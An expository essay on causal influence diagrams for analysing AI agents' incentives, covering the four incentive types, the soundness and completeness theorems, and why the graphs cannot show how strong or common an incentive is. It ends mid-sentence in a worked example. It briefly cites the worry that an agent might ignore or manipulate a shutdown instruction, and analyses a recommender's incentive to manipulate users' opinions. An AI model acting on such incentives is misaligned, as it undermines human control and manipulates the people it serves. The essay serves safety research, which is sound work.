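# What Causal Graphs Can and Cannot Show About an Agent's Incentives: Presence, Frequency and Strength

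## Causal influence diagrams and four kinds of incentive

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent a decision, the utility that the decision-maker tries to maximise, and other variables relevant to either. Its arrows show what directly causes what, and what the decision-maker knows when choosing. Researchers in AI safety draw CIDs to study the incentives of artificial agents, meaning the things that a system could usefully learn or change in pursuit of its objective. They worry, as Carey (2024) explains in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, that success at an autonomous task is hard to specify with perfect accuracy, so the objective that designers assign will often reward behaviour they did not want. In the worst case, that behaviour might include ignoring or manipulating an instruction to shut down.

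An analyst can identify some incentives from the graph without knowing any probabilities, which is part of the method's appeal. Sometimes the graph alone can rule out an incentive. But if the graph leaves an incentive possible, a particular system may still not have it, and the analyst can infer little from the graph about how strong the incentive would be.

### Relation, function and number

Influence diagrams are older than AI safety. *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy) traces their first use to 1973, when the Decision Analysis Group at Stanford Research Institute used them in a project for the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The group modelled political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to see whether the agency should commit more intelligence resources. It also tried to measure the value of the information the agency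 produced, so this first use already involved the size of an incentive to know something.

Ronald Howard and James Matheson, whose paper is considered the founding one on the method, distinguished three levels at which a person can specify a model. At the level of relation, one states only that profit depends on revenue and cost. At the level of function, one adds that profit equals revenue minus cost. At the level of number, one supplies the revenue and cost, which determine the profit. The same levels apply under uncertainty. Relation then means which variables depend on which, function means the probability distribution of each variable given the ones it depends on, and number means the distributions of the variables that depend on no others. Together, the three levels determine every probability in the model.

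A CID specifies only the first level. The strength of an incentive is a difference between expected utilities, or something close to it, so it is undefined until the other two levels are specified.

### Nodes, arrows and policies

A CID is a directed acyclic graph, which means that its links have a direction and following them never leads back to the starting node. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use three types of node: decision nodes, utility nodes, and chance nodes for everything else in the environment. Arrows stand for direct causation, except that an arrow into a decision means the agent observes the variable at its tail before choosing. Older influence diagrams did not require all arrows to be causal. In the review by Bielza and colleagues, for instance, an arrow into a chance node represents probabilistic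 dependence.

The running example in the 2019 paper is a fitness tracker. A machine learning system recommends a calorie intake (the decision) to maximise the user's fitness (the utility). The best intake depends on how physically active the user is, which the system cannot measure, so it uses a step count instead. In the diagram, arrows run from activity to step count and fitness, and from the recommendation to fitness. An information arrow runs from step count to the recommendation.

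A policy specifies the agent's decision, or a probability for each possible decision, for every combination of things the agent might observe. The model's parameters cover every node except the decision, because the agent chooses it. Once a policy $\pi$ is added, the model gives a probability for every outcome, and hence an expected utility $V^{\pi}$, the average utility weighted by those probabilities. An optimal policy attains the highest possible expected utility, written $V^{*}$.

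In an example from Bielza and colleagues, an electricity firm must choose between a conventional reactor, an advanced one and none at all. The conventional reactor has a 98 per cent chance of earning $8 billion and a 2 per cent chance of losing $4 billion, so its expected profit is $7.76 billion. The advanced reactor would earn $12 billion if it succeeded, but it has a 24.4 per cent chance of a limited accident and a 9.6 per cent chance of a major one, and its expected profit is only about $5.5 billion. Without further information, the firm should build the conventional reactor. If the firm sees the result of a component test before it chooses, its policy specifies a choice for each of the three possible results. The best policy is to build the advanced reactor after an excellent result and the conventional one after a good or bad result, which raises the expected profit to $9.13 billion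 before the cost of the test.

### From a graph to a model

A structural causal influence model (SCIM) is a CID with its functions and probabilities filled in. Each variable other than the decision gets a function that computes its value from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and from a random noise term of its own:

$$V = f_V(\text{parents of } V,\ \varepsilon_V)$$

The noise terms are independent of one another, and each has a specified distribution. Together they stand for everything about a particular case that the graph leaves out. In the fitness example they might include how this user's body reacts to food and how badly this tracker miscounts.

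In 2019, Everitt and his co-authors attached conditional probabilities to the nodes instead of functions. Conditional probabilities describe how often outcomes occur across cases, which is enough for many purposes but not for working out what would have happened to the same person under a different decision. With functions, an analyst can keep that person's noise terms fixed, change one thing, and run the case again. Two of the four incentives below depend on being able to do this.

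Usage of the term "CID" varies. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a recent application of the same formalism, uses "CID" for the graph and its probabilities together. An advantage of using the term for the graph alone is that it separates the relations between variables from the functions and numbers.

To intervene on a variable $X$ and set it to $x$, written $do(X=x)$, the analyst replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves all the other functions unchanged. This can affect only variables downstream of $X$. Suppose someone shakes the fitness tracker until it reads 10,000 steps. The recommended calorie intake may change, and through it the user's fitness, but the user's activity does not. By contrast, observing a reading of 10,000 without intervening is evidence that the user has been active. A subscript marks the value a variable takes after an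 intervention, so $D_x$ is the decision that results when $X$ is set to $x$. A softer kind of intervention gives $X$ a new function of the same parents instead of a constant.

### When one variable carries information about another

D-separation is a test on the paths of a graph. If two variables pass it, they are guaranteed to be independent once certain others are known. The test needs no parameters and relies on three patterns, each with a variable in the middle.

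- **Chain.** Add to the fitness example an estimate of walking distance that some program computes from the step count. Activity then affects step count, which affects the estimate. Someone who does not know the step count can learn about activity from the estimate. Someone who does know it learns nothing more, because knowing the middle of a chain blocks the path.
- **Fork.** Activity affects both the step count and the user's fitness. The step count therefore carries information about fitness, although neither causes the other in this part of the graph. Knowing the activity itself would block that path too.
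- **Collider.** A burglar and a small earthquake can each set off an alarm. The two causes are independent, and here the path is blocked to begin with. Learning that the alarm has rung opens it: a person who then hears of an earthquake has less reason to suspect a burglar. A telephone call from the security company, which is a consequence of the alarm, opens the path in the same way.

Longer paths are strings of such three-node pieces, and a path carries information only if every piece is open. If no path between $X$ and $Y$ is open given a set $Z$ of known variables, then $Z$ d-separates $X$ from $Y$, and $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$ whatever the parameters are. If some path is open, $X$ and $Y$ are dependent given $Z$ under at least one choice of parameters, but under other choices they may be independent, or too weakly dependent for anyone to notice.

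### Two example diagrams

Everitt and colleagues introduced two small diagrams in *Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective* (2021), and both are useful for fixing the definitions.

The first is a grade predictor at a hypothetical university. The decision is the predicted grade, and the utility is the prediction's accuracy, which depends on the predicted grade and the student's actual grade. The actual grade is at the end of the causal chain race → high school → education → grade. The predictor observes the student's high school and gender, but not race. Gender's only arrow goes to the prediction, so by assumption gender does not affect grades.

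In the second, a recommender system chooses which posts to show a user, and its utility is the number of clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly (posts → clicks), because people click on some posts more than on others, and through the user's opinion (posts → opinion → clicks). The designers would like the system to use only the direct route.

### Value of information and response incentives

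*Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* boils the four incentives down to a question each, beginning with what the agent wants to know before it decides. Value of information (VoI) makes this exact. Take a variable $X$ that is not downstream of the decision $D$. Find the best attainable expected utility when the agent observes $X$, then the best attainable when it does not. There is positive VoI if

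$$V^{*}_{X \to D} \;>\; V^{*}_{X \not\to D}$$

The agent picks a new optimal policy in each of the two cases. In the first diagram, high school can have VoI because it carries information about the real grade through education. Gender and race cannot. The path from race to grade runs through high school, which the predictor already sees, so race adds no information. A variable can have VoI even if it isn't observable. For example, the fitness system would benefit from knowing the user's activity, though no sensor reports it.

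In the reactor problem, the firm can expect $9.13 billion with the test result and $7.76 billion without it. The definition requires only that the first number be larger, so a gain of one dollar would also satisfy the inequality.

Response incentives concern the decision itself. A variable $X$ has one if every optimal policy changes its decision under some intervention on $X$. In symbols, for every optimal policy there are a value $x$ and a setting $\varepsilon$ of all the noise terms such that

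$$D_x(\varepsilon) \;\neq\; D(\varepsilon)$$

Everitt, Fox and colleagues call a change a post-policy intervention if the agent has no chance to adapt its policy to it. In their example, Mr Jones decides whether to water his lawn after reading the weather forecast. His watering responds to interventions on the forecast, and also to interventions on the weather if the forecast tracks it.

In the grade predictor example, race has no value of information but can still have a response incentive. An intervention on race can change which high school the student attends, and a predictor that relies on high school will then predict a different grade. Checking only for value of information would miss this incentive.

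Once the optimal policies are fixed, the definition of a response incentive does not mention utility. It also requires only that the decision change under one intervention and one setting of the noise, so a policy that altered its prediction for one student in a million would count the same as one that altered it for every student. Everitt, Fox and their co-authors list this as a limitation of graphical analysis, which can only distinguish an agent with some incentive to respond from an agent with none. For a system meant to switch off on command, one would also want to know whether it responds appropriately.

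### Value of control and instrumental control incentives

The other two incentives run in the opposite direction, from the agent to the world. Value of control (VoC) is the gain in best attainable expected utility from being able to set a variable as well as the decision. Let $g$ be a new function for $X$, using the same parents as the old one. There is positive VoC if

$$\max_{\pi,\, g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g}] \;>\; \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]$$

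If a grade predictor could also set the real grades, it could give every student the same grade and predict it without error. Controlling the grade would therefore have value for the predictor unless its predictions were already perfect. Value of control (VoC) does not depend on whether the agent can actually control the variable. For example, Mr Jones would gain from controlling the weather, even though his sprinkler does not affect it.

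An instrumental control incentive (ICI) narrows this down to variables through which the agent's decision actually influences utility. Under every optimal policy, the decision's effect on utility through the variable must be nonzero. The recommender's posts change clicks directly as well as through opinion, so the definition uses a nested counterfactual, one "what if" inside another, to isolate the effect through opinion. Giving the recommender full control of the opinion would not isolate this effect, but would only give VoC again.

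When a recommender follows its optimal policy for one user, it shows certain posts, the user's opinion shifts, and the user clicks some number of times. If it had shown a different set of posts, $d$, the user would have come to hold the opinion $X_d$, which the opinion function gives when this user's noise terms are kept fixed. A second run keeps the original posts but sets the opinion to $X_d$. The resulting number of clicks is $U_{X_d}$, the utility if the variable took the value it would have had under another decision. Because the posts are the same in both runs, any difference in clicks is due to the opinion alone.

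Averaging over users who look the same to the recommender gives the definition. Write $\mathrm{pa}_D$ for what the agent observes. There is an ICI on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ and some alternative decision $d$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}_D]$$

Everitt, Fox and their co-authors also picture an ICI by giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy influences the world only through $X$, and the other influences it in every other way. If the first copy affects utility, $X$ has an ICI. The predictor has no ICI on the student's grade, because the prediction does not affect the grade in that diagram.

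How close an ICI comes to intention is debatable. In *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) present the ICI as a sign that the agent's policy is chosen to manipulate part of its environment, such as a user's preferences. They use a separate notion, impact, for what an agent affects "intentionally or otherwise". But the formula requires less than manipulation. Because it tests only for a difference, it also holds when the optimal posts worsen the user's opinion and lose clicks as a result, but gain more clicks directly. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a related test, which asks whether the agent would choose differently if its decision had no influence on the variable. If direct clicks are enough to determine which posts are best, a recommender could have an ICI on the user's opinion and still show the same posts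 without that influence.

All four definitions give a yes or a no, and each has a criterion that an analyst can check on the graph alone. When the parameters are known, one can also compute a quantity behind each answer. For VoI, VoC and the ICI this quantity is measured in units of utility, but for a response incentive it is a change in the decision, so the four would not share a common scale even if all the numbers were known. The signs of these quantities also behave differently. VoI and VoC are never negative for an agent facing a single decision on its own, because it can always ignore an extra observation or decline to use an extra power. But when other agents adapt to what it knows, more information can leave it worse off, as Everitt and colleagues point out.

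## What the soundness and completeness theorems prove

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that the graphical criteria for all four incentives are sound and complete for diagrams with a single decision. Soundness means that if a criterion excludes an incentive, no model with that graph has it. Completeness means that if a criterion does not exclude an incentive, at least one model with that graph has it. An analyst with an accurate CID of a real system can therefore rule out an incentive, but cannot confirm from the graph alone that the system has one.

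### The four criteria

The table lists the criteria and the variables that pass them in the two example diagrams. A dashed arrow stands for a directed path, a series of arrows that all point the same way. Two variables are d-connected if they are not d-separated. The recommender's diagram contains the posts, the clicks, the user's original opinion, the opinion that the posts influence, and a model of the user's opinions, which the recommender consults before it chooses.

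| Incentive on $X$ | A graph with one decision $D$ admits it if and only if | Grade predictor | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoI ($X$ not downstream of $D$) | $X$ is d-connected to a utility downstream of $D$, given $D$ and the agent's other observations | high school, education, grade | original opinion, opinion model |
| Response incentive | the minimal reduction has a path $X \dashrightarrow D$ | race, high school | original opinion, opinion model |
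| VoC | the minimal reduction has a path $X \dashrightarrow U$ | race, high school, education, grade | original opinion, opinion model, influenced opinion |
| ICI | the graph has a path $D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$ | none | influenced opinion |

The table omits accuracy and clicks, which are the utilities themselves and pass the last two tests trivially.

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues gave a procedure for checking by hand whether a graph admits VoI for $X$. The person checking marks the decision and everything the agent observes except $X$, then traces a route from a utility downstream of the decision. The route moves backwards along the arrows, never through a marked node. It can turn forwards at any point, but after that it can turn back only at a marked node. If such a route reaches $X$, the graph admits VoI for $X$.

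In the grade predictor, the route backwards from accuracy passes through grade and education until high school blocks it. High school is marked because the predictor observes it, so the route does not reach race. The other arrow into accuracy comes from the predicted grade, which is also marked because it is the decision, so the route does not reach gender either. To test high school itself, the analyst removes its mark, and the route then reaches it.

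The last two rows differ on the user's original opinion and the opinion model. The recommender could gain from setting these variables but cannot affect them with its posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the ICI on the influenced opinion could arise because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so posts that provoke strong emotions would raise the click rate.

### Observations the agent can ignore

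The minimal reduction is the original graph without the arrows into the decision from nonrequisite observations, which are those that cannot help the agent decide. An observation is nonrequisite if it is d-separated from the utilities downstream of the decision, given the decision and all the other observations. In the grade predictor, only gender is nonrequisite, so the reduction drops the arrow from gender to the predicted grade and keeps the one from high school. In the recommender, the opinion model is requisite, so the reduction is the same as the original graph.

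We can delete these arrows because every model has an optimal policy that ignores all the nonrequisite observations. We can construct one from any optimal policy by choosing one possible value of the nonrequisite observations, such as "female" for gender. The new policy acts as the old one would have acted on that value, whatever the true value is. Utility is independent of the nonrequisite observations given the decision and the remaining observations, so the new policy has the same expected utility as the old one.

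The definition tests observations one at a time, but the reduction deletes them together, which could remove useful information. Suppose an agent has two thermometers that always agree. Each is worthless given the other, but losing both would leave the agent worse off. Probabilities allow this situation, but d-separation rules it out, because if each of two variables is d-separated from utility given the other, the pair is also d-separated from utility. In a graph where the temperature affects both thermometers and the utility, the test keeps both thermometers.

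The soundness proofs for response incentives and VoC both use an optimal policy that ignores nonrequisite observations. If the reduction has no directed path from $X$ to the decision, changes in $X$ cannot affect the decision under this policy, so some optimal policy does not respond to $X$. For VoC, suppose that $X$ has no directed path to utility in the reduction and that the agent may choose a new function for $X$. Whichever function it chooses, some optimal policy for the altered model ignores the nonrequisite observations, and under that policy $X$ has no effect on utility. The agent could therefore have done equally well by following the same policy with the old function.

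Before Everitt and colleagues proved the VoC criterion in their 2019 preprint, the only known graphical condition was that the variable must be upstream of a utility. Gender meets this condition in the original graph, through the path gender → predicted grade → accuracy, but fails the VoC criterion because the reduction removes the first arrow.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, wrote the response criterion as three conditions instead. A directed path must lead from $X$ to something the agent observes, that observation must be d-connected to a utility given the decision and the other observations, and the decision must affect that utility. Their example is a lecturer who wants good test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The number of graduate students in the class meets all three conditions, since the lecturer knows it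 and it affects attendance. The lecturer also knows the reviews of a recent paper, but they carry no information about test results. Student illness would be useful to know about, but the lecturer cannot learn of it in advance, so it has no path to an observation.

### Every model, or at least one

Write $\mathcal{S}(G)$ for the set of all SCIMs with graph $G$, and $C(G, X)$ for the statement that $X$ passes the criterion in $G$. The two halves of each theorem are then

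$$\text{Soundness:}\quad \neg C(G,X) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{for every } M \in \mathcal{S}(G),\ X \text{ lacks the incentive in } M$$

$$\text{Completeness:}\quad C(G,X) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{for some } M \in \mathcal{S}(G),\ X \text{ has the incentive in } M$$

If $X$ fails the test, it lacks the incentive in any system that the graph describes correctly. If $X$ passes, no test based on the graph alone could correctly rule out the incentive, and a particular system with that graph may have it or lack it.

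What an exclusion guarantees also depends on the quantifiers in the incentive's definition. A response incentive requires every optimal policy to respond to the variable. Excluding it therefore guarantees only that some optimal policy does not respond, and a designer might end up with a different one. For example, a grade predictor could use gender to choose between two equally good predictions and still be optimal. Excluding an ICI gives a stronger guarantee, because the proof applies to every policy, optimal or not.

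### The proof for instrumental control incentives

The ICI theorem has the shortest proof of the four. For an ICI on $X$ to exist, $U_{X_d}$ must differ on average from $U$, where $U_{X_d}$ is the utility if $X$ took the value it would have had under another decision $d$.

For soundness, suppose the graph has no directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility. Then at least one half of the path is missing. If there is no path from $D$ to $X$, a different decision leaves $X$ as it was for every setting $\varepsilon$ of the noise terms, so $X_d(\varepsilon) = X(\varepsilon)$. Setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. If instead there is no path from $X$ to a utility, $X$ may change, but utility cannot. In both cases

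$$U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon) \quad \text{for every } \varepsilon$$

and two quantities that are equal for every setting of the noise are also equal on average. The argument never mentions a particular function or probability, which is why it holds for every model with the graph.

For completeness, suppose the path exists, and label its nodes

$$D = Z_0 \to Z_1 \to \dots \to Z_n = U$$

with $X$ somewhere along it. Let the decision be 0 or 1. Let each later node on the path copy the one before it, and set every variable off the path to 0. Utility then equals the decision, and the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which earns 1. Now set $X$ to the value it would have had under the decision 0. That value is 0, and the nodes after $X$ copy it along to the utility. So $U_{X_0} = 0$ while $U = 1$, and $X$ has an ICI.

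Applied to the recommender, the construction gives a model with two kinds of post. A user's opinion is a copy of the post they last saw, and clicks are a copy of the opinion. The graph still has a direct arrow from posts to clicks, but the function for clicks ignores it, and the user's original opinion has no effect on anything. The model is not a realistic description of users, but one example is enough for the proof, and a model that copies values along a path is the easiest to check.

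A model with the same graph and no ICI is just as easy to write down. If clicks copy the posts directly, whatever the opinion is, the graph keeps the same arrows but changing the opinion doesn't change the clicks. The completeness proof is therefore no evidence that any real recommender has the incentive, or of how often models with this graph have it.

For the same reason, quite different concepts can share a graphical criterion. Carey shows that a graph admits an intention to influence $X$, in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense, under the same condition as an ICI, and the proof uses the same copying model. In a specified model, one can be present without the other, but no test on the graph alone can distinguish them.

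### Why information needs a proof of its own

Completeness for VoI is harder to prove than it may seem, because it does not follow directly from the completeness theorem for d-separation. That theorem shows that if two variables are d-connected, they are dependent under at least one choice of parameters. It does not by itself prove that a variable d-connected to utility is worth observing in some model.

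That conclusion does not follow from the theorem, because utility can depend on a variable even when observing it would not raise the best expected utility the agent can attain. Suppose utility is $X + D$, where $X$ is a coin toss scored 0 or 1, and the agent sets $D$ to 0 or 1. Utility depends on $X$, but the best decision is 1 however the coin lands, so the agent gains nothing by observing $X$. In other models, $X$ determines only how widely utility varies around a fixed average, so an agent that maximises expected utility has no use for it.

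Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen attempted a completeness proof in 1999, but Everitt and colleagues find a gap in it. Nielsen and Jensen argued that an observation is requisite if the probability distribution of utility, given the decision and the observations, depends on that observation. This dependence does not by itself show that the observation can change the expected utility an agent attains.

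Everitt and his co-authors also object to the criterion itself. Nielsen and Jensen's version tests whether $X$ is d-connected to utility given all the observations, including $X$. Taken literally, this gives the wrong answer for the grade predictor. High school is one of the observations, so conditioning on them d-separates it from accuracy, and the test would class it as useless. The correct criterion removes $X$ from the conditioning set and adds the decision.

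The replacement proof uses the response incentive to build a model in which the information increases the agent's utility. In the grade predictor example, with race as $X$, every variable takes the value −1, 0 or 1. Race is always 1. High school is race multiplied by a fair coin toss of +1 or −1, and education and grade copy high school. Accuracy is the grade multiplied by the prediction. The best policy is to predict the value of high school, which always gives an accuracy of 1.

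If an intervention sets race to 0, high school also becomes 0, and the coin toss no longer reaches the predictor. Whatever it predicts from a 0, the prediction cannot always match a grade that was +1 in half the cases and −1 in the other half. So under every optimal policy, the intervention changes the prediction for some setting of the noise. Race therefore has a response incentive, even though everybody in this model has the same race and the value 0 never occurs without an intervention.

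Longer routes from an observation to utility may pass through colliders, and for these the model uses a row of coin tosses. The agent can see the first coin and whether each pair of neighbouring coins match. By multiplying these observations together, it can work out the last coin, which determines its utility. If it can't see the first coin, it can't work out the last one from the matches alone. VoI completeness then follows in one more step, because if $X$ is an observation and every optimal policy depends on it, an agent that could not see $X$ would get a lower expected utility. Everitt and colleagues describe their proof as the first correct one, and note that two other groups reached the same result independently in 2020, after a preprint had appeared.

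### What a verdict depends on

Soundness applies to systems that the graph describes correctly. An arrow allows one variable to affect another but does not require it, as the copying model shows, so the important assumptions in a graph are its missing arrows, which rule out direct effects. The predictor's diagram excludes incentives on gender only because whoever drew it assumed that gender does not affect grades. If the diagram had an arrow from gender to grade, gender would pass the tests for VoI, response incentives and VoC. Leaving out a common cause of two variables also assumes that none exists, because a SCIM's noise terms are independent of one another.

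An analyst who is unsure whether one environmental variable affects another can always draw the arrow. Every model that fits the old graph also fits the new one, with a function that ignores the extra parent, so the new graph admits every incentive the old one did and perhaps more. But a graph with too many arrows is less informative, and one in which everything affects everything else excludes very few incentives. Changing the arrows into the decision, by contrast, can remove one incentive and add another. If the predictor stops observing high school, the graph no longer admits a response incentive on race, but it now admits VoI for race. A predictor that later gained access to race by some other route, such as an unexpected correlation with its inputs, might then use it.

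The proposed fix for the recommender also depends on a missing arrow. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, rather than for users' actual clicks. The influenced opinion then has no path to the utility, so the ICI on it disappears. This works only if the predictions do not depend on the influenced opinion. If the model were trained on people who had already read many of the recommender's posts, its predictions could incorporate the effects of those posts, and the diagram would be wrong. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on how many clicks each post would receive if users saw it on its own. Carey adds that the user's opinion must also be robust to unintentional influence, because a recommender with no incentive to change it might still do so by accident.

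Observing a system's behaviour may not be enough to decide which diagram is right. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* compares two models in which the decision $D$ is 0 or 1 and a second variable $W$ copies it. Utility is $W + D$ in the first model and $2D$ in the second, where no arrow runs from $W$ to utility. Any given policy produces the same probabilities for all three variables in both models. The optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 2. If $W$ took the value it would have had under the decision 0 while $D$ stayed at 1, utility would fall to 1 in the first model but stay at 2 in the second. So $W$ has an ICI in the first model but not in the second.

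To tell the two apart, someone would have to intervene on $W$ separately from the decision. The paper also says $W$ has positive VoC in the first model, but this is true only if $W$ can exceed 1. If $W$ can only be 0 or 1, the agent already earns the maximum. A second pair of models, which differ only in the direction of one arrow, shows that conclusions about response incentives and VoC also depend on causal claims that the agent's behaviour does not reveal.

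Sometimes both diagrams are defensible descriptions of the same system. Carey's example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, is a Q-learner, a reinforcement learning system that estimates how much reward will follow each possible action and takes the one with the highest estimate. The natural diagram treats the whole system as the agent and reward as its utility. The action affects the next state of the environment, which affects the reward, so the graph admits an ICI on the next state.

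But an analyst could treat only the part of the program that picks the action as the agent. Its utility is then the estimate, which depends on the current state and the action. The next state is no longer on a path to the utility, so the ICI is gone. The physical system has not changed, and Carey points out that its influence on the next state could be as finely tuned to the objective as before. The action has a high estimate because of its effect on the next state, even though the second diagram classes this as a side effect. Excluding an ICI therefore gives little reassurance when the utility in the diagram summarises the effects that worried the designers. More basic modelling principles might help to settle which variables count as decisions, but according to Carey, the principles available so far still depend on which variables the analyst treats as physical and which as causal mechanisms.

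### More than one decision

All four theorems concern a single decision. When an agent makes several decisions, its incentive at one can depend on what it does at the others. Carey illustrates this with a lock that opens on the combination 9, 9. An agent that has chosen 9 for the first digit has an ICI on the second, because the second digit determines whether the lock opens. An agent that has chosen 8 has no such incentive, because no second digit will open the lock.

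He therefore distinguishes four versions of each incentive, according to whether it must be present under all policies for the other decisions, all optimal policies, at least one optimal policy, or at least one policy of any kind. Each version implies the next. In the lock example, the incentive on the second digit is present under all optimal policies but not under all policies. Testing for the last version amounts to treating the other decisions as chance variables, whose functions can be anything. If the single-decision criterion rules out a response incentive or an ICI in the resulting graph, all four versions are absent, because the last is the weakest.

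Exclusions therefore still hold when there are several decisions, but completeness does not extend in the same way. A single-decision incentive may exist only because the other decisions follow some foolish rule, such as opening with an 8 on a different lock. Passing the test then shows that the weakest version of the incentive is possible, but does not settle whether the stronger versions are.

Researchers have proved more about VoI for observed variables, and the results depend on whether the graph is soluble. In a soluble graph, the decisions can be ordered so that each can be optimised without knowing which rules the earlier ones followed. Any graph in which the agent remembers everything it has seen and done is soluble. In 2022, Chris van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt proved a complete criterion for all soluble graphs.

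Insoluble graphs arise when an agent forgets, or when two agents with a common goal see different things. Suppose one player sees a coin and holds up a red or a blue card, and a partner who sees only the card must name the side that landed face up. The partner cannot choose a good rule without knowing what the first player means by red. Carey, Sanghack Lee and Robin Evans studied such graphs in a paper that forms part of Carey's thesis. They showed that in many cases where the strongest known criterion does not rule out that an observation has value, the observation does have value in some model with that graph. This was a step towards a complete criterion, but the general problem was still open when Carey finished the thesis in June 2024. Until someone solves it, the strongest known criterion may not rule out value for an observation in an insoluble graph even when the observation has no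 value in any model with that graph.

Carey notes that if another player will observe the agent's policy and respond strategically, the two policies may influence each other by routes that the diagram does not show. Incentives that the single-agent criteria exclude could then arise. But a rational opponent behaves in fewer ways than an arbitrary environment, so an analysis that took this into account could sometimes exclude more incentives.

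### What the authors say about strength

The theorems concern only whether an incentive is present. Everitt and colleagues, who proved them, write that the results "will not help with subtler comparisons, such as the relative strength of different incentives". They present this as a trade-off, since an analyst can reach formal conclusions without knowing how strongly the variables affect one another. The analyst must still know which variables affect which. Everitt and colleagues think this requirement is less of a problem for artificial agents than elsewhere, because the causal structure often follows from the designer's choices.

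Carey repeats the point twice in his thesis. At the end of the chapter on incentives, he writes that the criteria's "output says nothing of the strength of incentive present", which can be established only with detailed knowledge of how strong the causal relationships are. In the concluding chapter, when discussing relevance to safety, he writes that the theorems "can only address the presence of incentives rather than their strength". He thinks much of what matters for safety depends on exactly how one variable responds to another.

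Carey also says the criteria are most useful to an expert who knows what causes what but not the size of the effects. Someone who knows less cannot draw the graph, while someone with abundant experimental data may be able to calculate the safety or fairness property directly, without the graph. Some environments have no fixed graph because which variables affect which depends on what has already happened. For these, he suggests using trees of possible events instead. He adds that even for such an expert, nobody had yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph permits it.

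## How often a permitted incentive is present

Carey leaves open how often a permitted incentive is present. D-connected variables are dependent for almost all choices of parameters, and he thinks a similar argument might settle the question for incentives. In the simplest cases, the argument works for instrumental control incentives (ICIs) but fails for value of information (VoI), which can be zero across a large part of the parameter space.

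### Meek's theorem

The argument comes from Christopher Meek's paper *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (1995). A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable, so it resembles a CID that has its probabilities filled in but no decisions or utilities. A network is faithful if its only independences are the ones that d-separation guarantees. Meek proved that if the variables are discrete and the entries of all the tables are drawn at random from a smooth distribution, the probability of getting an unfaithful network is zero.

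The smallest example is the graph $X \to Y$, where both variables are 0 or 1. Let $p$ be the probability that $X = 1$, and let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the probabilities that $Y = 1$ when $X$ is 1 and when $X$ is 0. The two variables are independent if the probability that both equal 1 is the product of their separate probabilities, which simplifies to

$$p\,(1-p)\,(q_1 - q_0) = 0$$

Each model is a point in a cube with coordinates $p$, $q_1$ and $q_0$. The equation holds on two faces of the cube and on one plane that cuts through it. These surfaces have no volume, so a random point in the cube has probability zero of lying on one.

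The general proof has the same form. $A$ and $B$ are independent given $C$ if, for all their values,

$$P(a,b,c)\,P(c) = P(a,c)\,P(b,c)$$

Every probability here is a sum of products of table entries, so each equation holds only where some polynomial in the parameters is zero. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set without volume. Whenever the graph d-connects $A$ and $B$ given $C$, Meek constructs a model in which they are dependent given $C$, and one such model is enough to show that the polynomial is not zero everywhere. A graph has only finitely many possible independences to check, and a finite union of sets without volume also has no volume.

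If an incentive were absent only where some polynomial was zero, one model with the incentive would be enough to show that almost all models of the same graph have it. This makes Carey's suggestion attractive, because the completeness proofs already supply such a model, built from copying and coin tosses, for every graph that admits the incentive.

In 1993, Peter Spirtes and colleagues proved the same result for linear models with normally distributed noise. Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, extend it to much wider classes, including networks with no restriction on their probability distributions. The space of unrestricted distributions is so large that it has no standard equivalent of volume, so they prove instead that the faithful distributions are dense, meaning that every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it, and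 open, meaning that a faithful distribution stays faithful under any small enough change.

### Why the argument fails for value of information

Suppose an agent can act or abstain, and can see which of two equally likely states the world is in. Acting gives a utility of 2 in the first state and 1 in the second, and abstaining gives 0 in both. Acting is better in either state, so VoI is zero even though utility depends on the state, as with the coin toss in the previous section.

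This result holds under small changes to the payoffs. If each of the four payoffs moves by less than 0.5 in any direction, acting still yields more than 0.5 in both states and abstaining yields less. Utility still depends on the state, and VoI is still exactly zero. The models without VoI therefore fill a solid region of the parameter space. In Boeken et al.'s terms, the models with positive VoI form an open set but not a dense one.

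The proof breaks down because VoI is a difference between two maxima. Let state $s$ have probability $p_s$, and let $u(a,s)$ be the expected utility of action $a$ in that state. Then

$$\text{VoI} = \sum_s p_s \max_a u(a,s) \;-\; \max_a \sum_s p_s\, u(a,s)$$

For any fixed policy, expected utility is a polynomial in the parameters. The maximum over policies can follow different polynomials in different regions of the parameter space. Wherever a single action is best in every state, the two terms are equal, so VoI is zero. One model with positive VoI therefore shows only that VoI is positive somewhere, not whether it is positive in other regions.

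Meek's theorem also assumes that every variable's table is drawn at random, but an agent chooses the table for its own decision. An agent that always acts has a table of ones and zeros, which a random draw would almost never produce. Its decision is independent of the state even though the graph has an arrow from the state to the decision.

How large is the region without VoI? A worked example gives an answer for one simple family of decision problems, though it is not a general theorem. Let there be $n$ actions and $k$ states, each with positive probability, and let the agent observe the state perfectly. Draw all $nk$ payoffs independently from the same continuous distribution. In each state, every action is equally likely to be the best, and the states are independent of one another. A particular action is best in all of them with probability $(1/n)^k$, and there are $n$ actions, so

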